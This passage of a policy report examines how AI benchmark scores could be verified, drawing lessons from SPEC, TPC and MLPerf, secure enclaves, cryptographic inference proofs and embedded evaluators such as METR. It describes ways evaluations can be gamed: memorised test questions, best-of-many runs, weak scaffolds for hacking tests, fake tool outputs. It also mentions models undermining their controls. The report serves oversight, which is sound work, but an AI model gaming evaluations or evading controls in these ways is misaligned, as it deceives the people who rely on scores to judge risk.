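Outsiders may also be unable to test the model. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refused to answer most of the questions. To measure what a model could do without its safeguards, a tester needs a version that the public can't use. Some tests also require people who understand biological weapons or advanced hacking, and publishing the questions could be dangerous. A rule against in-house tests would remove some of the most useful evidence about risk.

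But a developer can contribute this knowledge without controlling the questions. It could supply the harness, recommend settings and give the test owner a version of the model without safeguards, while the owner chose the questions and kept the answers. If only the developer's staff could write a hazardous test, a few outside specialists with the right clearance could add questions that the developer had not seen. A large gap between the model's scores on the two sets of questions would be a reason to investigate.

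## How the computer industry reviews results submitted by vendors

Like AI developers, computer makers test their own products and publish the scores. They have done so for decades, and customers use the results to choose processors, servers and database systems. Three industry bodies write the rules for many of these tests and review the results. Almost everyone who submits a result sells the product being tested, so all three bodies have had to deal with conflicts of interest from the start.

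### What SPEC requires

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a nonprofit that grew out of work by four computer companies in 1988. Its best-known tests measure how quickly a computer runs demanding programs. The result depends on the processor, the memory and the compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. A better compiler can make the same program run faster on the same machine.

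The current version, SPEC CPU 2026, has 52 benchmarks in four suites. SPEC supplies the programs, and the tester supplies the machine and the compiler. SPEC's software runs each program three times and uses the median time, or runs it twice and uses the slower time. It also checks that the program's output is correct.

SPEC requires any company that publishes a score to disclose enough for someone else to reproduce it. This includes the hardware, the software, every setting that differs from the default, and an explanation of each compiler option. The company can tune the compiler separately for each program to get a "peak" score. To publish that score on SPEC's website, it must also publish a "base" score, for which it uses the same compiler options throughout a suite.

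The product must also be on sale, or every component has to become available within three months of publication. If the company learns that the finished product will score more than 1.75% lower overall, it has to publish a new result.

A committee of SPEC members reviews each result that a company wants on SPEC's website. SPEC employs no independent auditor for these tests, and its rules state that it assumes the tester is honest. According to SPEC's (2024) policies, a typical review takes two weeks. The chair assigns each result to at least one primary reviewer, who should not work for a company that supplied technology affecting the score. The committee can ask for corrections or vote to reject the result, and the tester can appeal to a steering committee and then to the board.

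Reviewers mostly read the disclosure and don't normally rerun the test, though SPEC can demand a new run if the tester seems to have broken the rules. Companies may publish scores elsewhere without review, but any SPEC member can then request the full results file. The company has ten working days to provide it, and the contents become public.

### The Intel compiler

In 2024 SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 published results for servers with Intel processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*. An early count, in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization*, was over 2,000. Most of the flagged results were for Sapphire Rapids, a generation of server processors.

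The problem was in Intel's compiler and involved one program, which converts documents between formats and appears in two of the suites. According to the note added to a result first published by SPEC (2023), the compiler improved this program's speed "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". The change had "narrow applicability", meaning it would do little for other programs.

The note doesn't describe the change, but an invented example shows how such a change could work. An engineer who knew the order in which the test program reads its data could make the compiler arrange the data in memory in that order. The test program would run faster and still give correct answers, but a customer's program that read its data in a different order would run no faster.

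SPEC combines the programs' speeds with a geometric mean, so speeding up one program raises the whole score. In a suite of ten programs, making one 50% faster raises the overall score by about 4% (1.5^(1/10) ≈ 1.04), which could decide a close comparison between two processors.

Reviewers probably missed the problem because the change was inside the compiler, so a disclosure that listed the compiler and its options could still look normal. A rerun would not have exposed it either, since anyone using the same server and compiler should have gotten the same score. An AI model that has memorized a test is hard to catch for the same reason.

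TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal audit at SPEC. To find such a change, someone has to look at what the compiler does to the program, or notice that one program speeds up far more than similar ones.

SPEC's note on the Intel results is milder than the invalidation that some news reports described. In it, SPEC said that it will publish no more results that use the optimization and is keeping the existing ones for historical reference. When SPEC finds a published result non-compliant, its policy is to replace the scores with "NC" and state the reason at the top of the page, but the note doesn't use that term. The milder treatment may have been fair to server makers such as Dell, which had submitted results using Intel's compiler and may not have known about the change.

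### Telling a real improvement from a trick

SPEC had long required optimizations to be useful beyond its own benchmarks. The 2026 rules go into much more detail about "benchmark specials", optimizations tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they wouldn't reasonably apply to real software.

Some compiler behavior counts as a benchmark special almost automatically, such as recognizing a SPEC program by its name or depending on information that could only have come from the benchmark. A company can defend an optimization by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the optimization on to the median of ten with it off. When these tests conflict or are inconclusive, the committee weighs other evidence, such as whether the conditions that trigger the optimization would occur in ordinary software.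 SPEC must be able to inspect the code and data of any program a company offers as evidence.

A registry of AI scores could use a similar test. If a developer's model improved by 15 points on a programming benchmark, the registry could check whether it had also improved on programming tasks that someone else wrote without copying the benchmark's style. This test would be harder to run than SPEC's, because an engineer can switch off one compiler optimization and leave the rest alone, while removing one set of examples from a model's training usually means training it again.

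### Audits and advertising at the TPC

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) sets tests for database systems, which handle work such as orders and payments, and relies on auditors to review the results. TPC's *Disclosure Requirements* describes the procedure for TPC-D, a benchmark from the 1990s. An auditor certified for that benchmark had to review the result, and the vendor had to file a full disclosure report before announcing the score. The result then stayed "in review" for 60 days, during which any member company could challenge it. A technical board handled the challenges, and the membership confirmed the board's decisions.

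The auditor examines the test before the score is public, and rivals can then read the report and look for anything the auditor missed. The vendor normally pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to keep the vendor happy, but a successful challenge from a rival would embarrass both.

The TPC also polices advertising. In 2009 Oracle ran advertisements in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* with the slogan "Sun + Oracle is Faster", comparing a system it planned to sell with a published result from IBM. Oracle had no audited result for its system but promised figures for October 14. IBM complained, and the TPC fined Oracle US$10,000, according to iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads*. The TPC announced the penalty in *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009), about two weeks before the figures were due.

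The fine was tiny for a company of Oracle's size, so the public reprimand was probably the greater punishment. Such fines are rare. In a report reposted on Slashdot, the TPC's administrator said that only a fairly serious violation leads to a fine. The previous fine was $5,000, against Microsoft in 2005.

A vendor can also skip the review and publish results from its own version of a test. In June 2020, Nvidia announced that one of its systems had run a TPC data-analysis benchmark 37 times faster than the previous record holder. BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021) reports that about seven months later, in January 2021, the TPC accused the company of altering the test and failing to submit official results. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing and said it was working with the TPC to submit official results.

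The TPC allows people to adapt its tests. Under its fair-use guide, they must state that their results are derived from a TPC benchmark and are not comparable with official ones.

### How rivals review MLPerf entries

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks, run by the industry group MLCommons, that measures how fast a computer system can train an AI model or produce answers with one. It tests the speed of the hardware and software, not what the model can do. In the "closed" division, every company has to use an equivalent model and method, which makes the speeds comparable. The "open" division allows more changes.

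MLCommons requires each company to submit its code, the scripts for running it, a description of the system and the logs from every result. For tests of answering speed, a standard program sends the questions and writes the logs. About a week before the deadline, the organizers distribute random numbers that this program must use. Companies therefore can't use logs from before that date, but they can still run the test many times during the final week and submit their best result.

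In the rounds of 2022, 26 days passed between submission and publication. In that time the companies inspect each other's work:

- In the first week, each company must review at least one other company's entry. An objection has to cite the lines of code at fault and the rule they break.
- In the second week, the accused company responds, and the review committee tries to reach a consensus. If it can't, the companies that submitted entries vote, with one vote each.
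- In the third week, companies fix their code and can withdraw any of their results.
- In the fourth week, MLCommons publishes the results and the code together.

If the committee rejects a fix, it can ask the company to move the entry to the open division or withdraw it. The committee may also accept an entry with a fault that changes performance by less than 2%, provided the company corrects the fault next time.

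Companies may vote on objections to their own entries. MLCommons justifies this as a "balance of interests", since competitors also sit on the committee. One self-interested vote rarely changes the outcome when many companies vote, but it often would if only three or four took part.

Some entries also get an audit. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes how an auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, connects to the company's system remotely and checks that it matches the one in the submission. The auditor then picks some of the tests and has them run again. By convention, a difference of more than 2% counts as material.

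The auditor can also check whether the system is looking up stored answers. To test this, the auditor asks the company to damage the AI model slightly, for example by removing one of its layers. A system that uses the model to compute its answers should then run at about the same speed but give bad answers. If the answers are still good, the system probably looked them up.

MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark, so it can control how companies advertise their MLPerf scores. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that skips the review to write "unverified" next to each score. A company told that a claim breaks the guidelines must take it down within three business days. MLCommons can also issue a public statement, bar the company from future rounds or, if violations continue, permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

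### The three systems compared

| | SPEC CPU | TPC | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before publication | A committee of members | A certified auditor | Rival companies, plus auditors for some entries |
| What is rerun | Usually nothing | The auditor reviews the vendor's own test | A selection of tests, in audits |
| Who bears the cost of review | Members, through dues and staff time; non-members pay a fee | The vendor | The companies that enter, through staff time |
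| Penalties | "NC" in place of the scores | Reprimands and fines for misleading advertising | Move to the open division, withdrawal, or a ban for misleading advertising |
| What the public sees of failed results | Published pages stay up, with the reason | Public reprimands | Nothing about entries withdrawn during review |

Outsiders can't easily work out how often review changes a result. MLCommons keeps the objections and votes confidential and deletes the private copy of the submissions after the next round, so an outsider can't tell whether companies withdrew two results or 200. SPEC never removes a published page, so anyone can count the results it has marked, but that count leaves out results that fail before publication. Counting results can also mislead, because a single fault can affect many of them. In the Intel case, one fault in one compiler affected more than 2,600 results.

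### Why rivals make good inspectors

A rival vendor has the knowledge and the motive to find faults. Its engineers have usually tried to speed up the same programs, so they know which gains are plausible and where someone might cut corners. An auditor with no competing product may know less and has less to gain from another week of reading code. Knowledge and motive also helped to expose the C3b structure 2HR0, which was first questioned by a group that had solved the same protein.

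SPEC's rules use an invented example to show how vendors can challenge each other's results. Company A advertises a score of 1,000. After a member requests the results file, Company B sees that the machine needed 50 chips and ran in a mode meant for a single user. Company B can then tell customers that its own machine scored 999 with 25 chips in normal use. SPEC doesn't have to punish Company A, because Company B can use public facts to weaken its claim.

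But rivals look hardest for faults that hurt them. Many server makers sell machines with Intel processors, and Intel's compiler raised all of their scores. A reviewer at one of these companies could check another's result without breaking SPEC's conflict-of-interest rule, but had no commercial reason to question the compiler. The optimization distorted comparisons with servers that used other makers' processors much more than comparisons between two servers that both used it.

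Companies that repeatedly review each other may also be lenient, since each knows its own entries will be reviewed too. MLCommons tells reviewers not to argue over details just to disqualify a competitor. This keeps the process manageable, but reviewers following that instruction would look much like reviewers being lenient, and the confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from telling which is happening.

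The work also favors large companies. MLPerf entrants must register and start attending meetings at least eight weeks before the deadline. A company on the steering committee that oversees SPEC's CPU tests has to devote the equivalent of a full-time engineer to SPEC's work. The members that can spare the staff also write the rules and choose the benchmarks, and customers have little influence. MLPerf's entrants can set the rules aside by a two-thirds vote when the rules conflict with the aim of fair and useful benchmarks.

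### What would work for AI scores

Several of these rules would transfer easily to AI evaluations. SPEC's rule on base and peak scores is a precedent for showing the score from a standard setup beside the score from the developer's own setup. A registry could label unreviewed scores "unverified" and require developers to repeat the label in advertisements. It could also give a developer ten working days to hand over its transcripts after advertising a score.

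SPEC can enforce such rules because anyone who uses its tests must accept its license, and MLCommons can because it owns a trademark. Many AI benchmarks are free to download, and their owners have no similar way to enforce rules on developers. The registry could still control the use of its own name, allowing developers to call a score "registered" only if they followed the rules.

Taking the median of three runs, as SPEC does, would reduce but not eliminate the benefit of picking a lucky result. In the earlier example of the best of ten runs, picking the best of ten medians instead would cut the expected gain from about 1.5 points to about 1, and the developer would need 30 runs.

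The 2% limit that MLPerf auditors use would not work for the registry. For a score of 78%, it allows a difference of about 1.6 points. In the example of 500 programming tasks, two honest runs would differ by more than that nearly a third of the time by chance alone. The registry would have to set a separate limit for each benchmark, based on repeated runs.

Review by rivals would also be riskier for AI evaluations than for computer benchmarks. An MLPerf reviewer sees a competitor's code, but that code is later published. SPEC tells members not to use a new technique they discover in a rival's result until the review is over. Rivals who read AI transcripts would get private test questions and training material that might never become public. The registry could let rivals file objections based on public information and have its own staff read the transcripts. This would protect the secrets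 but lose much of the rivals' expertise.

Rivals may not want to object to the results of tests of dangerous abilities. If all the developers benefit from a weak setup that makes their models look harmless, none of them has much reason to complain about it, just as the server makers had little reason to complain about Intel's compiler. A company might still like to show that a competitor's model is better at hacking than the competitor reported.

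The biggest difference from AI evaluation is that a skeptical customer can buy a server and test it. SPEC can more easily assume that testers are honest because a false score may be discovered this way. Nobody outside the company can run such a check on an unreleased AI model, and a released model may have changed since it was tested.

The hardware bodies partly solve the problem of reviewing results for products that are not yet on sale. MLPerf accepts "preview" results, but the company must submit the finished product in a later round, and MLCommons marks the preview as invalid if the product doesn't perform at least as well, allowing for noise. An AI registry could mark a score as provisional until it had tested the released model. Under that rule, Meta would have had to release the version of Llama 4 that earned its high rating on Chatbot Arena or lose the rating. SPEC can mark a result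 "NA" if an important part of the system goes off the market for 30 days or more within 90 days of becoming available. A registry could use a similar rule to discourage developers from replacing a model soon after its test.

For a hacking test, the registry would have to reverse the preview rule and void a score if the released model turned out to be more capable than the tested one. But by then the developer might already have used the low score to justify the release. A later correction can help the next buyer of a server, but it can't undo the release of a dangerous model, especially one whose files anyone can download. And if the developer uses the model only inside the company, there is no public release for outsiders to test.

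## Having someone else run or witness the test

In the expense claim example, only a call to the hotel could expose the false bill. A registry of AI scores likewise needs evidence about the run that doesn't come only from the developer. The table lists six ways to get it, roughly from weakest to strongest. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training produces.

| Method | What it establishes | Who can check it | Added cost | Model size shown |
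|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and time-stamped logs | The file existed by a certain time and nobody has changed it since | Anyone | Almost none | Any |
| Run on the registry's machines | These weights got this score | Registry staff | The price of the run | Any model whose weights the registry has and can afford to run |
| Rerun through the public interface | The service on sale gets about this score | Anyone with an account | The price of the run | Any model on sale |
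| Secure hardware | This program tested this model and produced this score | Anyone who trusts the chip's maker | About 48 times the price per token on an ordinary GPU | 8 billion parameters |
| Cryptographic proof | This model gave this reply to this prompt | Anyone | 72 to 94 times the computing | 400 billion parameters |
| Evaluators inside the company | What the developer did, as far as the evaluators can see | The evaluators | Weeks or months of skilled work | Unreleased frontier models |

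### Signed logs and outside runs

To make a signed log, the harness calculates a fingerprint of the transcripts when the test ends. The developer signs the fingerprint with a private key, and an independent service adds the time and its own signature. This exposes later edits, but the developer could have forged the transcripts before signing. The registry can reduce the time available for forgery by having the harness submit each transcript as soon as the model finishes a task. That would stop a person from forging transcripts by hand, but perhaps not a second model that writes the answers as the test runs.

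If the registry has the weights, it can run the whole test itself. Developers of closed models rarely share their weights, so for those models the registry can only run the harness and send the questions to the developer's servers. It sees the answers but can't tell which model wrote them. A badge like Hugging Face's, which certifies where the harness ran, also doesn't show which model answered when the model runs somewhere else.

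Outsiders who use the public interface can't see which model is answering either, but they test the service that customers buy. The main risk is that the developer recognizes the tester's account and sends the tester's questions to a better model. Testers can guard against this by repeating some questions from ordinary accounts.

Before a model's release, outsiders can't test it through the public interface, so they need the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, and the other three covered open-weight models from Chinese companies.

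### Secure hardware

Some processors can seal off part of a computer, called an enclave, so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign a statement of which software the enclave is running.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to design a test in which the developer and the auditor don't need to trust each other:

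1. The auditor agrees on the test code and questions with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts up from a public software image, and the chip signs a statement identifying that image.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score, with a signed statement that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions.
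5. The statement goes into a public log.

This arrangement hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. It would solve a problem Epoch AI had with FrontierMath, when it had to give GPT-5.2 Pro its held-back problems through OpenAI's website.

The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. The enclave handled 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or 48 times as much. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but this compares a GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. Schnabl and colleagues think GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they left this for future work.

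The enclave had so little memory that the researchers had to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU. A second signed statement can certify that the compressed version came from the full one, but it can't show what the full model would have scored.

Anyone who relies on the signature also has to trust the chip's maker, which may be an interested party. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. Running the test on chips from several makers would make a false certificate harder to produce, but as Schnabl and colleagues note, it would create more places where the secrets could leak.

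Because only the score leaves the enclave, nobody can read the transcripts to look for cheating or grading bugs. That would be a serious loss for a registry. The enclave could also release the transcripts in encrypted form, with the registry holding the key.

### A proof for each reply

A cryptographic proof can be checked without trusting a chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with academic and industry researchers. The developer first publishes a commitment, a file that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. The developer can then attach to any reply a proof that the committed model produced it from the given prompt. The person checking the proof doesn't need the weights or a GPU.

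*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one high-end GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. Per GPU, proving is about 72 times slower than running the model normally, and 94 times slower at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a 24-thread processor checks it in about 17 seconds.

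That is practical for a short test. If a test had 500 questions, each totaling 1,024 tokens with its answer, one GPU could produce all the proofs in about 80 minutes. The registry would receive 9.4 gigabytes of proofs and need about two and a half hours to check them. Agent tests are much longer. At the same speed, the 2.5 billion tokens in Kapoor and colleagues' transcripts would take one GPU almost nine months.

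The registry could save most of this work by asking for proofs of only a random sample, chosen after the deposit. In the earlier example of a developer who altered 15 of 500 transcripts, a sample of 100 would miss all 15 only about 3% of the time. The developer could blame luck for a mismatch when the registry reran tasks, but not for a missing proof, provided the registry also fixed the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. Otherwise, the developer could keep generating answers with different numbers until it got a good one.

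For agents, though, the proof covers only what the model wrote, not what its tools sent back. A developer could put the answer in a fake search result, and the model's reply would still be genuine.

The software also needs checking. FlashProve exists in three forms: a paper, a formal version that the team proved secure with a proof assistant, and the code that people run. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that they match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

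### Genuine runs of a bad test

A score can be misleading even when its certificate is valid. A model trained on the test questions will do just as well on them inside an enclave or with a valid proof attached, just as a rerun would have confirmed the Intel compiler's inflated speeds. A developer that wants a low score on a hacking test can use a poor scaffold and have the result certified. Certification doesn't correct a faulty answer key either.

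Certificates also don't stop a developer from picking its best run. A public log of when each certified run began would reveal abandoned runs, as a list of unfinished test plans would, but it wouldn't reveal private practice runs.

A certificate for the test also doesn't show that customers get the same model. The developer would have to certify replies to customers too, so that anyone could compare the fingerprints of the weights. Both systems allow this. A company is unlikely to attach a proof to every reply, since that would take 72 times the computation, but it could agree to prove a few ordinary replies that the registry picks at random. Even if the weights matched, the instructions, safety filters and tools around the model could still differ.

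To find out what the developer trained on, how many runs it made and how hard it tried, somebody has to see its records or talk to its staff.

### Testing before release

Governments and private laboratories already test some models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had worked with the American and British government institutes, now called CAISI and AISI, and with outside laboratories including METR and Apollo Research. Its outside assessors received early versions of the o3 model and the final release candidates. Access to the final candidates is important because a score for an early version may not apply to the released model.

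A government institute doesn't depend on the developer for income, and it can employ people with clearance to work on weapons. But it can still test only what the developer provides, which for AISI did not always include a model's full reasoning. Governments can also have a stake in the results. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and it tests both American and Chinese models. Matching results from institutes in two countries would be more convincing than a result from either alone.

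Outside testers also tend to have little time. In 2025, METR raised concerns about how little time it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. A hurried outside test has the same effect as deliberately weak testing by a developer, so a registry should record how long the testers had.

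Outsiders also make mistakes, as METR did with a bug that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. When an outside result differs from a developer's, the registry needs transcripts from both.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

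Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

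| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each assessor, in a secure environment on site |
| Staff and length | Six people | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: a team for six weeks |
| Subject | The risks of Anthropic's models and of building them | Alignment (whether models act as intended), safeguards and monitoring |
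| Redaction | Anthropic can require some sensitive information to come out | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches the same conclusion. He still calls the partners credible and is glad that OpenAI invited them without being forced to.

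A narrow scope can still be useful. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception. This project is the closest of these to what a registry would need, because Transluce is examining the tests themselves. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training and in use inside the company. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of this work.

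METR takes no payment for its assessments, although it accepts free access to models. It is funded by donations and, according to its fundraising page, can't take them from employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic, by contrast, directly funds evaluations by the consulting firm Accenture, though it says pooled or government money would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture is also the largest business user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. It's hard to see how a paid evaluator with so much at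 stake in the company's products fully meets this standard.

Evaluators on site also learn from conversations with staff. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, so the rules should be in writing before the evaluator arrives. The protocol OpenAI published in November has a section on discussions with employees.

### What access has turned up

Outside reviewers with access to private material have found problems that the public could not have found. METR (2026) reviewed part of a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how people were using the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer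 as a "no".

A consistency check would catch an error like the miscounted answer if the developer deposited the survey responses with the result, but METR's objection to the survey itself took expert judgment. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a field supported that conclusion. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. A registry that recorded only whether the reviewer agreed with the developer would have left out the most useful part of the review.

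A second case concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August 2026 the company said publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but readers would probably have taken it to mean a lower figure.

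Access also lets evaluators examine a model earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses harm that happens while the company is using it internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't test through an interface. A registry has a similar reason to want an evaluator inside the company, who could check the training data for leaked test questions and use the computing records to count the runs, provided the agreement covered both.

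### Whether access makes evaluators dependent

In November METR published a fuller study of the research speedup, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose these redactions, and its report includes a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

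The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White broadly agreed with METR's findings and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". So even the committee had to take METR's word for what the evidence showed. By contrast, anyone can download the data behind a PDB structure and repeat the calculation.

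If readers have to take the evaluators' word, the evaluators' independence is very important. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges writes that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

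Some of the best evidence for this view comes from METR's early 2026 study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR needs good relations with the companies and says this affected its decisions. It pushed back only on redactions it considered fairly important, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

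The silent exit also allowed selective reporting, because a company that expected a bad report could have withdrawn, and readers would have seen only the companies that stayed. None of this shows that METR's published conclusions were wrong, and METR stands by them. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report also shows that it will publish findings a company dislikes. But METR agreed with that report's conclusion, and publishing a finding that could stop a profitable release would be a harder test.

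Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, raises a different worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that companies rarely make standardized safety claims that anyone could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. If evaluators deliver private judgments, other researchers can't examine the evidence and develop better standards. This worry applies less to a benchmark score, which is a specific claim that a registry can recalculate. An evaluator inside the company could answer narrow factual questions about the score, such as how many times the developer ran the test, and readers would rely less on private judgment.

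A registry could also make evaluators less dependent on the developer. It could choose the evaluators and pay them from depositors' fees, so that a developer could not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. It could announce each assessment when it begins and list any that end without a report. However, the developer could still refuse to give the evaluators access.

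## Who can require results to be deposited

A developer that refuses to give evaluators access can also refuse to deposit its results. If deposit is voluntary, a registry will mostly receive the results that developers like.

Medical researchers have measured how much this can distort a record. To sell a drug in the United States, a company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, good or bad. For a long time, it could choose which trials to publish. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's records with the journals for 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those had appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive. A doctor who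 read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

Crystallographers who kept structures to themselves usually did so because they had spent years on the work and wanted to use it before their competitors could. The PDB had to overcome that reluctance, but it seldom had to obtain a result that somebody wanted to hide.

### How the PDB's rules became compulsory

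In the PDB's early days, depositing structures was voluntary, and the head of the archive wrote to crystallographers to ask for them. By 1979 the archive held 53 structures. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) describes a campaign in the 1980s to get journals to refuse papers whose authors had not deposited the structure. Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals, and Fred Richards circulated a petition that almost 200 scientists signed.

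The International Union of Crystallography's *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989) argued that other scientists must have enough information to reproduce and verify a structure. But the guidelines asked only for the atomic model, left structure factors optional and let authors delay release. Journals, funders and the archive took almost 20 years to close these gaps.

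| Year | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | International Union of Crystallography | Recommended that authors deposit atomic models |
| Soon after | US National Institute of General Medical Sciences | Required deposit from the researchers it funded |
| 1996 | *Nature* | Adopted the union's guideline, with some discretion for its editors |
| 1998 | *Science* and other journals | Required release when the paper appears |
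| 2000 | International Union of Crystallography | Required structure factors for its own journals |
| 2008 | wwPDB | Required structure factors for every new crystal structure |

Before the 1998 change, *Science* let authors keep a deposited structure private for a time so that they could benefit from their investment. Wlodawer, Davies and colleagues (1998) objected that researchers could now solve a structure in less time than the hold lasted. A year before the new rule, depositors asked for a one-year hold on more than 75% of new entries. Within months of the change, the figure was under 22%, as Sussman (1998) reported in *Protein Data Bank Deposits*. The archive had also changed its software to offer release on publication, so the journals' rule may not explain the whole drop.

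*Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 2011–2013, 99.8% of new crystal structures came with both the atomic model and the data. Many still came too late for referees. Of the structures published in 2012 whose dates the researchers could trace, about a third reached the PDB only after the paper was submitted. Between 2000 and 2012, this happened with 69% of papers in *Nature* but only 5% in *Proteins*, which plainly told authors to deposit by submission. Many late deposits came in the last six days before acceptance, probably because the journal was waiting for them.

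Journals also had to ask for the validation report. *Acta Crystallographica Section D* began requiring one in 2010, and the wwPDB wrote to other important journals that year suggesting they do the same. *The Journal of Biological Chemistry* followed in 2012, as Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues (2013) recount in *Comment on Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review*.

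### One archive and one identifier

These rules were easier to enforce because the PDB was the only place to deposit, so an author who disliked them could not turn to a laxer archive. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* notes that users see the PDB as the definitive archive and that a second one would struggle to find an audience.

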